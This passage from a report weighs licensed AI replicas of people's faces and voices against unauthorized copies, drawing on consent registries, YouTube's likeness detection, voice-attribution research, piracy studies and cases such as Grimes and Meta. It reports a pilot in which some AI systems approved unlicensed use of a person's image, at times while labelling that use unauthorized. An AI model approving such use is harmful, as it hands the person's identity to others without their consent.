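The live reading also applies only to professional clones. For instant clones, Saygili and colleagues admit that "only the user's statement of consent stands in the way of misuse", but they plan to add live verification. ElevenLabs makes the same distinction between its instant and professional clones.

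Companies have some legitimate reasons for avoiding live readings. A producer with a signed licence would still need the actor at a browser at the right moment, and the estate of a dead celebrity could never supply a reading. A reading also proves only that the speaker took part, not that they knew how the clone would be used. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage recorded what Lovo's people sent them because they believed it was for research or test advertisements. Someone could include a consent check in a session like that without the speaker understanding what it was for.

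If every commercial service required a live reading, advertisers who wanted an unlicensed clone would have to use free software, and some would find it easier to get a licence. The requirement would not affect hobbyists and thieves who already use free software.

### A public record of permission

A person has to do a new live reading for each clone, whereas a registry would let them state their wishes once. In June 2026 the actress Cate Blanchett launched the Human Consent Registry at the European Parliament, according to *Actress Cate Blanchett launches a free registry tool* (Stanciuc, 2026). The registry came from RSL Media, a non-profit that Blanchett co-founded.

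People in the United States and the European Union can register for free with the Human Consent Registry. They fill in a form and choose whether AI use of their identity is permitted, permitted with terms or prohibited, according to Gizmodo's *Cate Blanchett Launches ‘Human Consent Registry’ to Help Protect Your Likeness*. They then receive an ID that AI systems can look up. People with agents can use an approved pathway instead, according to Computer Weekly's *Free utility tool stipulates how AI uses human name, image, likeness*. The registry builds on a standard that lets publishers attach terms to a web address. Venable's *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026) explains that the new version applies to a person's identity wherever it appears.

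The middle setting could help a licensing market most, because it shows a buyer that the person is open to offers. But RSL Media has since renamed itself the Human Consent Foundation, partly to make clear that "we are not a licensing organization" (Human Consent Foundation's *Protect Human Creativity*), so a buyer still has to agree on a price elsewhere.

Gizmodo found no apparent means of making AI companies comply. The foundation lists Creative Artists Agency, Tom Hanks and Meryl Streep as supporters, but none of the AI companies that would have to check the registry. The registry's records may be more useful after a violation. *Actor Blanchett urges use of consent registry in EU* (Newman, 2026) reports that they carry timestamps and could serve as evidence for regulators and rights holders. Under the NO FAKES Act, for example, a company that ignored a public "prohibited" entry would find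 it harder to argue that it didn't know.

Ren's November 2026 pilot suggests how AI systems might behave if they checked for consent. In 1,014 runs, Ren gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen and Kimi a picture of Ren's own face, a request from a fictional marketing team and a written record of permission. In the main test, Ren also told them that any use needed a valid authorization. The systems approved all 60 requests that had one and none of the 300 that did not, including those where the licence covered a different purpose or the person had withdrawn it.

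The systems were less reliable without the rule. When asked only to write an advertising brief and caption, they did so in 12 of the 75 runs that lacked a valid licence. ChatGPT wrote nine of the 12, each with a caveat about the licence.

Even with the rule, some systems treated Ren's AI-generated portrait as a synthetic performer when no licence existed and a record described the picture as AI-made. Wrongful approvals rose from 5 to 8 out of 30 runs when the record also named the marketing team as the image file's copyright holder. In nine of these 13 approvals, the system also labelled the use as unauthorized, so it had read the permission record correctly but treated permission as unnecessary.

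An explicit refusal prevented wrongful approvals. Ren found none in 30 runs with both a record of origin and a refusal. This is a reason to register a refusal, but people who have never heard of the registry have less protection.

When the record was missing or the marketing team claimed verbal permission, ChatGPT requested verification in 23 of 24 runs, while Gemini, Qwen and Kimi usually refused outright. Both responses prevent an unauthorized copy, but only a request for verification encourages the customer to get a licence.

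Ren supplied the permission records as text, so the pilot didn't test whether a system would recognize a face and look the person up. Ren is involved in a commercial project on authorized AI use of artists' likenesses.

### How YouTube finds a face

When these checks fail and somebody posts a clone, the person copied has to find it. YouTube began developing a tool for this in 2024 with Creative Artists Agency and opened it to creators in its partner programme the next year. YouTube's help page describes the process:

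1. A person over 18 agrees to biometric matching and submits a government ID and a short video of their face. Verification can take up to five days.
2. YouTube builds a template of the face from that video and from the person's own uploads.
3. The system scans each newly uploaded video once and compares the faces in it with the templates. It discards the data on faces that match nobody enrolled.
4. Possible matches appear in a list, which the person can filter by number of views or by the size of the channel.
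5. For each video, the person can request removal on privacy grounds, file a copyright complaint, or archive the match and leave the video online.
6. YouTube reviews any privacy complaint and may reject it, for instance because the video is parody or satire.

Because the system scans only new uploads, it may miss clones that were already online when the person enrolled. It can also list genuine footage, such as a clip from the person's own video on somebody else's channel. The person can't remove genuine footage under the privacy rules, though they may have a copyright claim.

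YouTube widened access to its likeness detection during 2026. In March it added a pilot group of officials, candidates and journalists (YouTube, *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists*). In April it added celebrities, talent agencies and management companies, according to Android Authority's *Say goodbye to celebrity deepfakes on YouTube* (2026). In December it opened enrolment to anyone with an account, according to Bell's *Anyone with a YouTube account can now enroll in its deepfake detection* (2026).

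YouTube has taken longer to detect cloned voices than cloned faces. Macdonald (2026), in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*, reported in September that YouTube was adding voice matching to make the tool more accurate. Stout (2026), in *Made on YouTube 2026*, described voice detection as still to come. Both could be right if YouTube used voices to confirm face matches but did not yet search for voices alone. On December 4, YouTube began introducing a separate tool that looks for AI imitations of participating artists' singing voices, according to Diab (2026), in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*.

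### Why so few people asked for removal

In March 2026 YouTube said that creators who had used its deepfake detection tool over the past year had flagged relatively few videos for removal. Amjad Hanif, a YouTube vice president, described most of what they found as "fairly benign or additive to their overall business", according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*.

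Hanif's explanation is that most of the copies do little harm. If so, a typical unauthorized copy on YouTube is closer to a fan's tribute than to a scam, and licensing has less harm to prevent.

Creators may also tolerate the copies despite disliking them. A video that uses a creator's face may bring viewers to the creator's own channel, and a complaint takes time and may fail. A creator whose income depends on publicity has more reason to tolerate copies than a voice actor whose clone competes for the same jobs.

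The low number may also reflect who could use the tool and what it could find. When YouTube made the statement, most of the people enrolled were creators in its partner programme, and schoolteachers and private individuals had no access. The tool then searched only for faces, so it could not have found a song or an audiobook in a cloned voice.

Genuine footage in the tool's results also makes the removal figures harder to interpret. Suppose the tool listed 1,000 videos, 700 of them genuine clips, and creators asked YouTube to remove 30 of the AI copies. They would have objected to 3% of the listed videos but 10% of the AI copies.

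YouTube gave no numbers, and as the host of these videos it has an interest in describing them as harmless. It could help settle the matter by publishing separate removal rates for creators, actors and politicians. If actors and politicians asked for removal much more often than creators, the March statement would be better evidence about creators than about unauthorized imitation in general.

### Payment after the fact

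YouTube is also considering letting people earn money from the copies it finds, Axios reports. The idea is modeled on Content ID, which YouTube built nearly 20 years ago to find copyrighted music and video in uploads. Rights holders can block a matching video or leave it online and collect the advertising income.

Suppose a fan uploads a song in a famous singer's cloned voice, and the singer finds it, leaves it up and receives the advertising income. The fan pays nothing and fills in no form, so the price and delay that keep fans out of the licensed market don't apply. At an assumed $2 per 1,000 views, a song with 50,000 views would earn the singer $100. A birthday greeting with 20 views would earn 4 cents without an agent having to read the script.

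Payment of this kind would turn unauthorized uses into licensed ones without preventing any copying. If fans had posted 1,000 songs and singers accepted payment for 400, the number of unauthorized songs would fall to 600, but all 1,000 would still be online. Fans might then make more songs because they expected singers to allow them. If the total rose to 1,300 and singers still accepted payment for 40%, 780 songs would be unauthorized, fewer than the original 1,000 but more than the 600 there would have been without the new songs.

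The scheme could discourage people who copy a singer to earn advertising income, since the singer would get the money instead. It wouldn't deter scammers who make money outside YouTube. It also couldn't repair the damage when a clone says something false or humiliating, so people would still need a way to have clones removed.

Artists can't yet earn money from the videos that YouTube's singing-voice tool finds, according to *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* (Flynn, 2026). Waleed Diab, who runs YouTube's recorded music business development, told Flynn that control and choice had to come first and "may lead to future opportunities". For now, a singer who leaves a video up is tolerating it rather than licensing it, because the two sides haven't agreed on a payment or on how long the permission lasts.

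### Tracing a cloned voice to one actor

A platform has to correctly identify the person a clone copies before it can pay them or remove the clone automatically. This is especially hard with voice actors, who perform many characters and may sound more like a colleague than like themselves in another role.

In *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, Kato (2026) tested how accurately software could identify 1,168 Japanese voice actors from about 63 hours of recordings. A computer model turned each recording into a list of numbers and was designed to give similar lists for recordings of the same person. Even with genuine recordings, the best combination of general models and statistical corrections chose the wrong actor 2.6% of the time. When it had to match recordings from different sources, the error rate rose to 13.0%.

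Kato then made clones and compared them with a list of about 1,100 of the actors. A comparison counted as a match if its similarity score passed a set threshold. The table compares a general model trained on English speech with one trained on Japanese voice actors. The same program made the clones in the first three rows.

| Recording tested | Result | General model | Specialist model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
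| Clone of a listed actor | The right actor passed the mark | 68.2% | 81.8% |
| Clone of a listed actor | The best match was an innocent actor who passed the mark | 19.0% | 1.5% |
| Clone of someone not on the list | A listed actor passed the mark | 54.4% | 13.6% |
| Invented voice | A listed actor passed the mark | 16.7% | 11.7% |

Genuine recordings of the unlisted people produced false matches at similar rates, which suggests that the errors arise mainly because trained voices sound alike, rather than from a flaw in the clones. Raising the match threshold reduces false matches but misses more clones. With the general model, the strictest setting cut false matches from 19.0% to 0.3%, but correct identification of the actor fell from 68.2% to 14.2%. At a similarly strict setting, the specialist model still identified the right actor 57.1% of the time, with almost no false matches.

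Even the specialist model would be too unreliable to use automatically if most of the voices on a platform belonged to people who weren't on the list. Suppose it checked 1,000 clones of unlisted people and 20 of listed actors, using the pass mark in the table. It would flag about 136 of the unlisted people's clones and correctly recognize about 16 of the actors' clones, so roughly nine in ten flags would be wrong.

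A wrong flag could also hurt the licensed market. Kato describes a company that lawfully clones one actor and then faces a claim from another who sounds similar. Buyers would have less reason to pay for a licence if a platform might remove their advertisement anyway. Kato recommends using such systems to find possible clones, letting them give no answer, and leaving the final decision to a person. Kato deliberately tested a simple method that no court or platform uses in exactly this form, so the error rates don't apply directly to YouTube, where the enrolled person reviews each match.

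### Copies that come back

Removing an image or clone from one site doesn't remove copies elsewhere. Sexual images are a way to test enforcement without licensing, because most of the people shown would never license an authorized version.

The Take It Down Act's criminal penalties took effect in 2025, and the law gave platforms a year to set up a removal procedure. Since May 2026, sites that host users' content have had to remove non-consensual intimate imagery within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties, so a victim doesn't have to identify the uploader or pay for a lawsuit.

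The Act relies on a complaint, so the victim still has to find the image, whereas YouTube's tool searches for enrolled people. The duty to look for identical copies also doesn't cover a new picture made with the same model, and someone with a downloaded LoRA can make one in seconds.

In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned all AI models of real people. 404 Media reported that by July users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, another large host of AI models. That is about one in seven of the almost 35,000 that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. The two counts come from different dates and miss private copies, but they suggest that the ban made many models harder to find, while dedicated collectors kept others available.

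MrDeepFakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfakes of celebrities, closed the same month. Its operators announced that a critical service provider had cut them off and that they had lost data. The site had run a forum where members taught each other to make deepfakes and took paid orders, so its closure removed a place to learn and find customers as well as the videos. But members kept any videos they had saved and the software they had used.

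Companies that supplied payments or technical services had enough power over the sites to bring about the ban and the closure without anyone having to identify an uploader, which is an advantage over suing individuals. A small forum that takes no card payments and can change hosts is harder to pressure this way.

Civitai's ban, the closure of MrDeepFakes and the signing of the Take It Down Act all came in May 2025. To find out whether sexual deepfakes became rarer, researchers would have to count them on many sites before and after that month. Even then, they would struggle to tell which event caused any decline.

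## What happened when legal supply met illegal supply in other markets

Researchers have measured such effects more successfully for pirated films, music and books. On known dates, sellers and courts changed what was available, often for only some titles or countries, so researchers could compare those with the rest. None of these studies involves copying a person, but they estimate how much illegal copying a legal offer prevents.

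### NBC leaves iTunes

In 2007 the US television network NBC supplied about 40% of the video on Apple's iTunes store. After the two companies disagreed over pricing, Apple removed NBC's programmes on December 1, while those from ABC, CBS and Fox stayed. *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers* (Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues, 2010) compared pirated downloads of older episodes from all four networks in the two weeks before and after the removal. The download data came from Mininova, then the most popular search site for BitTorrent, a system for sharing files directly between users' computers.

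Piracy of NBC's episodes rose 11.4% more than piracy of the other networks' episodes, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.4% to 19.4%. The two groups had followed similar trends until then, and no such gap appeared on the same dates a year later. Danaher and colleagues put the increase at about 48,000 extra pirated downloads a day. iTunes had been selling about 23,000 NBC episodes a day, so

*d* = 48,000 ÷ 23,000, or about 2.1.

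Each legal sale apparently prevented two illegal downloads. The interval for the extra downloads runs from 13,500 to 77,400, so *d* could be anywhere between 0.6 and 3.4 illegal downloads per legal sale.

A rate above 1 is possible because piracy is hardest the first time. A first-time pirate has to learn how to use BitTorrent and may have to get over some moral reluctance. After that, downloading another episode takes almost no effort, so people who could no longer buy episodes on iTunes may have downloaded more than they used to buy. Voice cloning could work the same way, since a producer who sets up cloning software for one project can use it again on the next.

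If that explanation is right, winning people back with a legal offer should be harder than keeping them from leaving. When NBC returned to iTunes in September 2008, piracy of its episodes fell by an estimated 7.7%, but the drop was not statistically significant. The new television season began at the same time, which made the data noisy. Likeness marketplaces resemble NBC's return more than its departure, because hobbyists were already sharing models of real people three years before ElevenLabs opened its Iconic Marketplace.

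Despite the high displacement rate, iTunes was preventing only about a tenth of the piracy that would otherwise have taken place. Before the removal, people pirated an average of 237 copies a day of each of 1,683 NBC episodes, or about 400,000 copies a day in all. A seller with few customers can't reduce that total by much, even if every sale prevents two illegal copies.

### Legal copies that cost nothing

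On July 6, 2009, ABC put nine of its series on Hulu, a free, ad-supported streaming site. Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Media Markets in the Digital Age*, compared these series with 62 others whose availability on Hulu didn't change. Over the next four weeks, pirated downloads of the nine series' latest episodes fell by 41%, while those of the other 62 fell by 23%. Piracy normally declines between seasons, so only the difference between the two declines is evidence about Hulu's effect.

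Hulu cut piracy of the nine series by an estimated 18%. With so few series, a difference that large would turn up by chance about 13% of the time even if Hulu had no effect. Estimates over shorter periods of one or two weeks were similar and somewhat less likely to be due to chance.

*The Effect of Subscription Video-on-Demand on Piracy* (Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and Smith, 2021) reports a more discouraging result from a randomized trial of about 10,000 households that had used BitTorrent. A telecommunications company gave half of them ten film and television channels, which normally cost $13 a month, free for 45 days. These households watched 4.6% more television, but on average they were just as likely as the others to use BitTorrent.

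Godinho de Matos and colleagues used past downloads to predict 150 films that each household would like, and the channels carried about 10% of them on average. They estimated that a household whose tastes matched the channels perfectly would be 18% less likely to use BitTorrent, so most of these households would have kept pirating even if a free service had offered every film on their list.

The trial understates the effect in one respect, because it mainly measured whether a household used BitTorrent at all. A household that pirated half as much would still count as a user, and the households with free channels downloaded 4.2% less from the internet overall. But the trial also gave the channels away, which a real seller can't do for long. Godinho de Matos and colleagues estimated that these households would pay at most $3.25 a month for a catalogue as large as Netflix's in the United States.

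By one estimate, music streaming has done better at reducing piracy. In *Streaming Reaches Flood Stage*, Aguiar and Waldfogel (2015) followed Spotify's growth in 21 countries during 2013 and examined whether piracy fell in a country when streaming there rose. They allowed for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected all of them in the same week. They found that every 47 extra streams prevented one unpaid download. That is a displacement rate of only 0.02, but it can't be compared directly with the NBC figure because a stream is a single listen, while someone who downloads a song can play it for years.

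The result reversed when Aguiar and Waldfogel compared artists instead of countries. Artists with more streams also had more piracy, probably because a hit attracts both people who stream and people who pirate. Comparing performers could mislead in the same way, since a star who sells many licensed replicas is likely to attract many unlicensed ones too. The published version, *As streaming reaches flood stage, does it stimulate or depress music sales?* (2018), again found that streaming displaced piracy, although it could not separate the effects of different streaming services.

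Streaming also replaced about one paid download for every 137 streams in the United States. At about 0.7 cents a stream, rights holders earned 96 cents from those 137 streams, compared with 82 cents from the sale they lost. So Spotify reduced piracy but left the industry's income roughly unchanged.

### Warnings, blocked sites and takedowns

France tried to deter piracy with a 2009 law known as HADOPI. Internet users received warnings for their first two offences. After a third, a court could fine them or cut off their internet access for up to a month. In *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*, Danaher, Smith and colleagues compared iTunes sales in France with those in five other European countries where sales had previously followed the same trend. Because the bill had spent months in parliament, they dated its effect from the peak in French Google searches for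 its name.

French sales rose 22% to 25% above the level predicted from the other countries' sales. The increase was larger for the kinds of music people pirated most, as we would expect if pirates had become customers. But the study measured sales rather than piracy, so it doesn't show how many illegal downloads the law prevented.

British courts ordered internet providers to block pirate sites in three rounds. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (2019) examines all three and finds that the effect depended heavily on how many sites the courts blocked at once.

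| Date | Sites blocked | Piracy | Use of legal services |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | The Pirate Bay alone | Small fall | No increase |
| November 2013 | 19 | Clear fall | Clear increase |
| November 2014 | 53 | Clear fall | 7% to 12% increase |

When The Pirate Bay disappeared, its users seem to have moved to other pirate sites, according to Danaher, Smith and Telang (2016). They report that the 2014 round of blocking more than doubled the number of blocked sites, and visits to the newly blocked ones fell by 90%. Users could still look for an unblocked site, but with so many blocked, some evidently found it easier to subscribe to a legal service.

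Closing a single site can raise legal sales if the site is large enough and holds the files itself. In January 2012 the US government shut down Megaupload, a storage service that was then the thirteenth most visited site on the internet. The site closed everywhere at once, so no country could serve as a comparison. Danaher and colleagues instead compared countries by how many people had used the site, and found that film sales grew more where more people had. They estimated that the shutdown raised digital film revenue by 6% to 10%.

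Book publishers have used private companies to search for pirated copies and have them removed. *Can Private Copyright Protection Be Effective?* (Reimers, 2016) compared sales of books before and after they received this protection with sales of other books over the same period. E-book sales rose by more than 14%, mostly because the removals stopped casual copying, though they had much less effect on professional pirates.

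*Internet piracy and book sales* reports an experiment in which similar titles were sorted into pairs or small groups, and half of each was randomly chosen for protection. Random selection matters because publishers might otherwise protect books that were about to sell well anyway, which would exaggerate the benefit. Protection made unauthorized copies harder to find. The experiment included too few books to measure the effect on sales precisely, though the estimate was similar to those in other studies.

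All of these measures operated where people could already buy what they had been pirating, so the studies can't show whether enforcement would have worked without a legal alternative. They do suggest that enforcement and legal supply help each other. In the trial with free television channels, legal supply without new enforcement barely changed people's habits, whereas the British blocks moved some pirates to services that were already on sale. This fits the earlier model of a buyer's choice, in which a licence becomes more attractive when its price falls or when unauthorized copying becomes riskier.

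Some of this research has financial ties to the entertainment industry. Godinho de Matos and colleagues disclose that their research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, which also supported the Hulu study, receives unrestricted gifts from the US film industry's trade association. In a draft of the French study, Danaher, Smith and colleagues (2012) disclose that the record industry's international body paid Danaher to present the results. Both industries campaign for stronger enforcement, so the findings that favour enforcement deserve more scrutiny than the finding that iTunes reduced piracy.

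### Letters about unlicensed photographs

Most of the pirates in these studies were private individuals. Businesses that use a photograph without paying are more like the advertisers and games studios that might clone an actor. For *Copyright Enforcement*, Luo and Mortimer (2017) worked with a large stock-photography agency that had found firms using its pictures without a licence. The agency sent the firms letters asking them to pay a settlement, and the researchers varied the letters.

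They first had the agency ask for a much smaller sum, but only slightly more firms settled. They then kept the smaller sum and added a message that pointed out the reduction and acknowledged that the firm might not have meant to infringe. Many more firms settled, and adding a deadline raised the number again.

A smaller demand is easier to pay, but it also suggests that the agency won't sue. Luo and Mortimer (2016) argue that these two effects largely cancelled out. They describe most such infringements as inadvertent, which would explain why the polite message worked so well. An employee may have taken a picture from a search engine without thinking about who owned it, and the firm would then rather pay than defend itself.

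In the second project, Luo and Mortimer's *Infringing Use as a Path to Legal Consumption* (2019), every firm caught using an expensive picture received an email with a link to license it. Some firms also received links to a much cheaper licensing site. According to Luo and Mortimer, those firms were fourteen times as likely to buy a licence as the others. That could still be a small share. If one firm in a thousand would have bought a licence without the cheaper links, only 14 in a thousand did with them.

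Price seems to have mattered far more in the second project than in the first, probably because the letters asked for money for something a firm had already done, so a lower figure weakened the threat, while the emails offered a product, which a lower price made a better buy. An agent who finds an actor's cloned voice in a small company's advertisement could hold firm about the past use, acknowledge that it may have been a mistake, and include a link to an affordable licence.

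But the firms had already infringed when the agency contacted them, so their payments compensated the owner without preventing the first unauthorized use. To show that cheap licences reduce copying, researchers would have to check whether the same firms paid before using the next picture.

### The ivory sale of 2008

Legal supply can also make an illegal trade grow. In 2008, four African countries sold stockpiled elephant ivory to China and Japan with international approval. The sale was meant to flood the market, lowering prices and making poaching less profitable, according to Save the Elephants' *Legal ivory sale drove dramatic increase in elephant poaching, study shows*.

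In *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?*, Hsiang and Sekar found an abrupt and lasting rise in the poaching figures after the legal ivory sale. Illegal ivory production grew by an estimated 66%, according to *Did a Legal Ivory Sale Increase Smuggling and Poaching?* from NBER, the research bureau that published their paper, and smuggling out of Africa rose by about 71%.

Hsiang and Sekar argue that a legal sale can increase illegal trade in two ways. It can attract new customers, for instance by making ivory seem respectable. It can also reduce smugglers' costs, because poached ivory is easier to sell when shops are full of legal ivory that looks the same. Together these effects can outweigh the illegal sales that legal ivory replaces, making *s* greater than *d* in this report's terms.

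The sale affected the whole world market at once, so there was no unaffected group of elephants for comparison. Other things, such as Chinese incomes or Chinese business activity in Africa, could have changed at about the same time. Hsiang and Sekar found no matching jump in natural elephant deaths, in the poaching of other species or in Chinese purchases of other precious materials. These findings make a general rise in Chinese spending on luxuries a less likely cause, but they can't exclude a change that affected only ivory.

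Critics also questioned the statistics. Fiona Underwood, a statistician who had worked on the monitoring data, objected to how the study combined sites that reported very different numbers of dead elephants. Hsiang and Sekar replied that the rise remained when they combined the sites in other ways. Even if they are right, the study covers one sale of one product, so it shows that a legal market can backfire but not how often.

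The two proposed causes have close parallels in the market for likenesses. New demand for ivory corresponds to the argument that licensed clones make copying people seem normal. The use of legal ivory as cover resembles Lovo's alleged sale of unlicensed clones to subscribers with a promise of full commercial rights. That promise would have been less believable if no company had sold genuine licences.

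It is easier to stop unlicensed clones from passing as legal than to do the same for poached ivory. Nobody can tell by looking at a carved tusk whether it was obtained legally, but a marketplace could give each licence a number that a platform or customer can check. Cheaper production also matters less for clones, because an unlicensed clone already costs almost nothing to make, whereas a poacher has to kill an elephant and ship the tusks.

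### Where the comparison breaks down

An episode from iTunes is nearly the same product as a pirated one, and NBC sells it to customers whatever their reason for watching. A licensed replica, however, comes with conditions that rule out many of the uses imitators want.

In the trial with free channels, the effect depended on how well the legal offer matched what people wanted. Suppose the effect was proportional to the match, so that a perfect match cut the number of pirates by 18% and a 10% match cut it by 1.8%. Free licences that covered only a tenth of what imitators wanted would then persuade fewer than one in fifty of them to stop. Proportionality is an assumption, and people who clone voices may behave differently from people who download films. But the price and delay of a real licence would make the effect even smaller.

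Advertisers value a performer's public approval and a contract they can show insurers, whereas NBC's approval of a download doesn't make the episode more enjoyable. Licences can therefore probably compete better for buyers like advertisers than the piracy studies suggest.

Blocking websites would also do less to stop people from cloning voices at home than to stop film piracy. Someone who wants a pirated film has to get the file from somebody else, so courts can block the sites that offer it, and rights holders can see which internet connections are sharing it. Someone who clones a voice at home from a lawful recording doesn't need such a site.

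The harm from piracy is even harder to compare with the harm from copying a person. Each illegal download of an episode costs NBC about the same, so researchers can count downloads, and a payment can cover the loss. But some copies of a person do far more harm than others, and no fee makes up for the worst harm.

### Which market resembles which kind of imitation

Commercial copying by an identifiable company most resembles the trade in photographs. The company can pay, it may have copied through carelessness or under an old contract, and a licence can cover exactly what it did, so a firm letter and an affordable licence have a good chance of working together. But while a stock agency will license almost any picture to almost anyone, a performer may not want to sell, as when Bette Midler turned down the Ford commercial.

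Fans who make songs and videos are more like the households that used BitTorrent, since they want entertainment and will pay little for it. Spotify shows that such people will use a legal service if it has nearly everything and takes no effort. Likeness marketplaces are far from offering that, but a scheme modeled on Content ID would come much closer.

Most people shown in AI-generated sexual images would never sell a legal version, so only the enforcement studies offer any guidance here. They suggest that closing one site mainly sends its users elsewhere, unless the site is as dominant as Megaupload was, and that blocking many sites together is more effective. But some British pirates gave up blocked sites because they could subscribe to a legal service instead. People who want sexual images of a particular woman have no such alternative, so they may search harder for another site or make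 the images themselves.

Fraud and political deception resemble the ivory trade in that the seller of the illegal product gains when people mistake it for the legal one. Fake celebrity endorsements are the clearest case. The comparison is weakest for phone scams that clone a relative's voice to ask for help, since nobody expects a relative's voice to be licensed.

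## Whether imitation fell where licences became available

No controlled study appears to have tested whether people copy a performer less once a licensed replica is available. The related studies that Ren compares with the November 2026 pilot propose rules for permission or test how AI systems behave, and none counts copies of people. Nobody appears to have counted one performer's unauthorized clones before and after the performer began licensing. The evidence consists of a few cases in which a licensed or permitted version has appeared, or soon will, and somebody recorded something about the copies.

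### Grimes invites everyone

In April 2023, a week after the fake Drake song "Heart on My Sleeve" came out, the Canadian musician Grimes told her followers that anyone could make songs with an AI version of her voice in exchange for half the royalties from any that succeeded. Michigan Public's *Grimes invites fans to make songs* (2023) reports that she told people to use her voice "without penalty" and said she might seek removals only over very toxic lyrics. She later said she wasn't sure she had the legal right to seek even those removals. Fans began posting songs immediately.

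Grimes's offer immediately authorized most imitations of her. A fan who had already cloned her voice could carry on as before, now with permission. Unauthorized imitation of her must have fallen, but only because she now permitted the copying.

Her permission soon came with more conditions. At the end of April, Grimes and CreateSafe, her manager's company, launched Elf.Tech, a website that converts anyone's recorded singing into her voice. CreateSafe lets users own the finished recordings and charges $9.99 a year to distribute them to streaming services. TuneCore, a distributor that joined in June, accepts only vocals made with Elf.Tech unless Elf.Tech approves an exception, and it rejects covers of copyrighted songs. Grimes gets half the revenue even if her voice appears for only a few seconds.

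Fans couldn't use TuneCore to release covers of other artists' songs in Grimes's cloned voice. AI covers were popular with hobbyists. *DeepDrake ft. BTS-GAN and TayloRVC*, by Feffer, Lipton and Donahue, describes a channel for them on AI Hub, an online community where people shared voice models. The channel apparently received hundreds of messages a day. Even this unusually generous licence excluded one of the main uses of cloned voices.

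The published figures on use of Grimes's offer are hard to reconcile. *Pop Star Invites AI Imitation* reports that by May 24, 2023, users had made more than 15,000 vocal tracks and submitted more than 300 finished songs to streaming services. In an interview that summer, Music Business Worldwide's *Generative AI is set to revolutionize the music business*, her manager Daouda Leonard said "hundreds of songs" were going out every day and hoped for 10,000 by the end of the year. Even 200 songs a day would have passed 1,000 in less than a week, but some months later NME's *Grimes makes over 200+ GrimesAI Records available for content creators* put the total since the launch at just "over 1000".

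The AI Musicpreneur's *Grimes* counts 168 releases on GrimesAI's Spotify page in June 2026. The page had about 38,000 monthly listeners, compared with 7.9 million for Grimes's own page. A release can contain several songs, and some songs may have appeared elsewhere, but these smaller figures look more reliable than the manager's.

One song can also account for many of the 15,000 vocal tracks. *How we made an official GrimesAI banger*, by the research group Water & Music, says two of the group's members had to cut their singing into two-line pieces and convert each one separately. If each song took 20 pieces, 15,000 tracks would make 750 songs.

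The pair waited four weeks between submitting their song and releasing it. They could have released it themselves with less trouble, but they wanted approval from Grimes's team and hoped she would hear the song and share it, benefits an unauthorized clone can't offer. However, they had set out to try her new tool, so the licence seems to have added an imitation of Grimes rather than replaced an unauthorized one.

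Feffer and colleagues come closest to counting unlicensed imitations of singers' voices. On May 31, 2023, about five weeks after Grimes's offer, they found models of nearly 400 artists on AI Hub and more than 50 on Uberduck, a commercial site. Michael Jackson had the most on AI Hub, with ten. Grimes was not in the top ten, so she had four at most. Her fans may have preferred the official tool, but rap and hip-hop dominated the site, so its members may never have been very interested in her. The researchers also recorded the date of each AI Hub post, so someone could check whether models of Grimes became rarer after April, but with so few models the result would depend mostly on chance.

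Other things changed that spring too. Free software could copy a singing voice from minutes of audio, which made imitation easier, while the removal of "Heart on My Sleeve" may have made some fans more cautious. Grimes doesn't seem to have expected her offer to stop anyone. In June 2026 she described it as a way to feel free when people were already cloning voices, according to Fortune (2026).

### Meta pays five stars

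Meta licensed some celebrities' voices and then hosted unlicensed imitations of others. Fortune (2024) reported that in August 2024 Meta was offering Hollywood stars millions of dollars for the right to record and use their voices. BBC's *Dame Judi Dench and John Cena to voice Meta AI chatbot* reported that the next month Meta introduced an AI assistant that could speak as Judi Dench, John Cena, Awkwafina, Keegan-Michael Key or Kristen Bell. MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Celebrity-Voiced AI Assistant* notes that Meta gave no details of the agreements.

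About a year later, Reuters found dozens of chatbots on Meta's services that impersonated celebrities without permission and flirted with users. The report, carried by KSL as *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission*, named Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez. Users had made many of the bots with Meta's chatbot-building tool. But a Meta employee had made at least three, including two "parody" versions of Swift, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

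The Annapurna Express' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* reports that three bots, two of them imitating Swift, drew more than 10 million interactions. Meta deleted about a dozen bots before the report came out and blamed failures to enforce its own rules.

None of the four women had licensed her voice for the assistant. This doesn't show that a licence protected the five stars who had, because Reuters named only a few of the celebrities involved, and Swift would attract imitators under any arrangement. A test would require counting bots of Dench, Bell and the others before and after September 2024, and comparing the counts with those for similar actors who had no deal.

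The licensed voices were also a poor substitute for the bots, since someone who wanted to flirt with an imitation of Swift would be unlikely to accept an assistant that sounded like Judi Dench instead. The chatbot-building tool is a better explanation for the unauthorized bots than the voice deals are, because it let people make them with little skill. If the bots later became rarer, the most likely reasons would be Meta's deletions and the bad publicity.

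The Meta case weakens the hope that a company used to paying for likenesses will stop copying them without permission. Meta had plenty of money and had recently negotiated with celebrities, yet one of its employees made unlicensed bots.

### Sora and the people who never opted in

Sora, the video app OpenAI released in September 2025, let users scan their own faces and allow other people to put them in AI-generated videos, a feature OpenAI called "cameos". *Dream machine* (2026) reports a million downloads within five days. Sora gave people an easy way to use a likeness with its owner's consent, although it was not a marketplace like the ones that sell voices.

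OpenAI's protections covered living celebrities who had not opted in, but not dead "historical figures". After users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that OpenAI called "disrespectful depictions", the company temporarily blocked his likeness, according to CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*. According to Creative Bloq's *What does OpenAI's Sora shutdown mean for the future of AI video?*, the app had few controls at first, but after the film industry complained, OpenAI also began requiring the owners of fictional characters to opt in.

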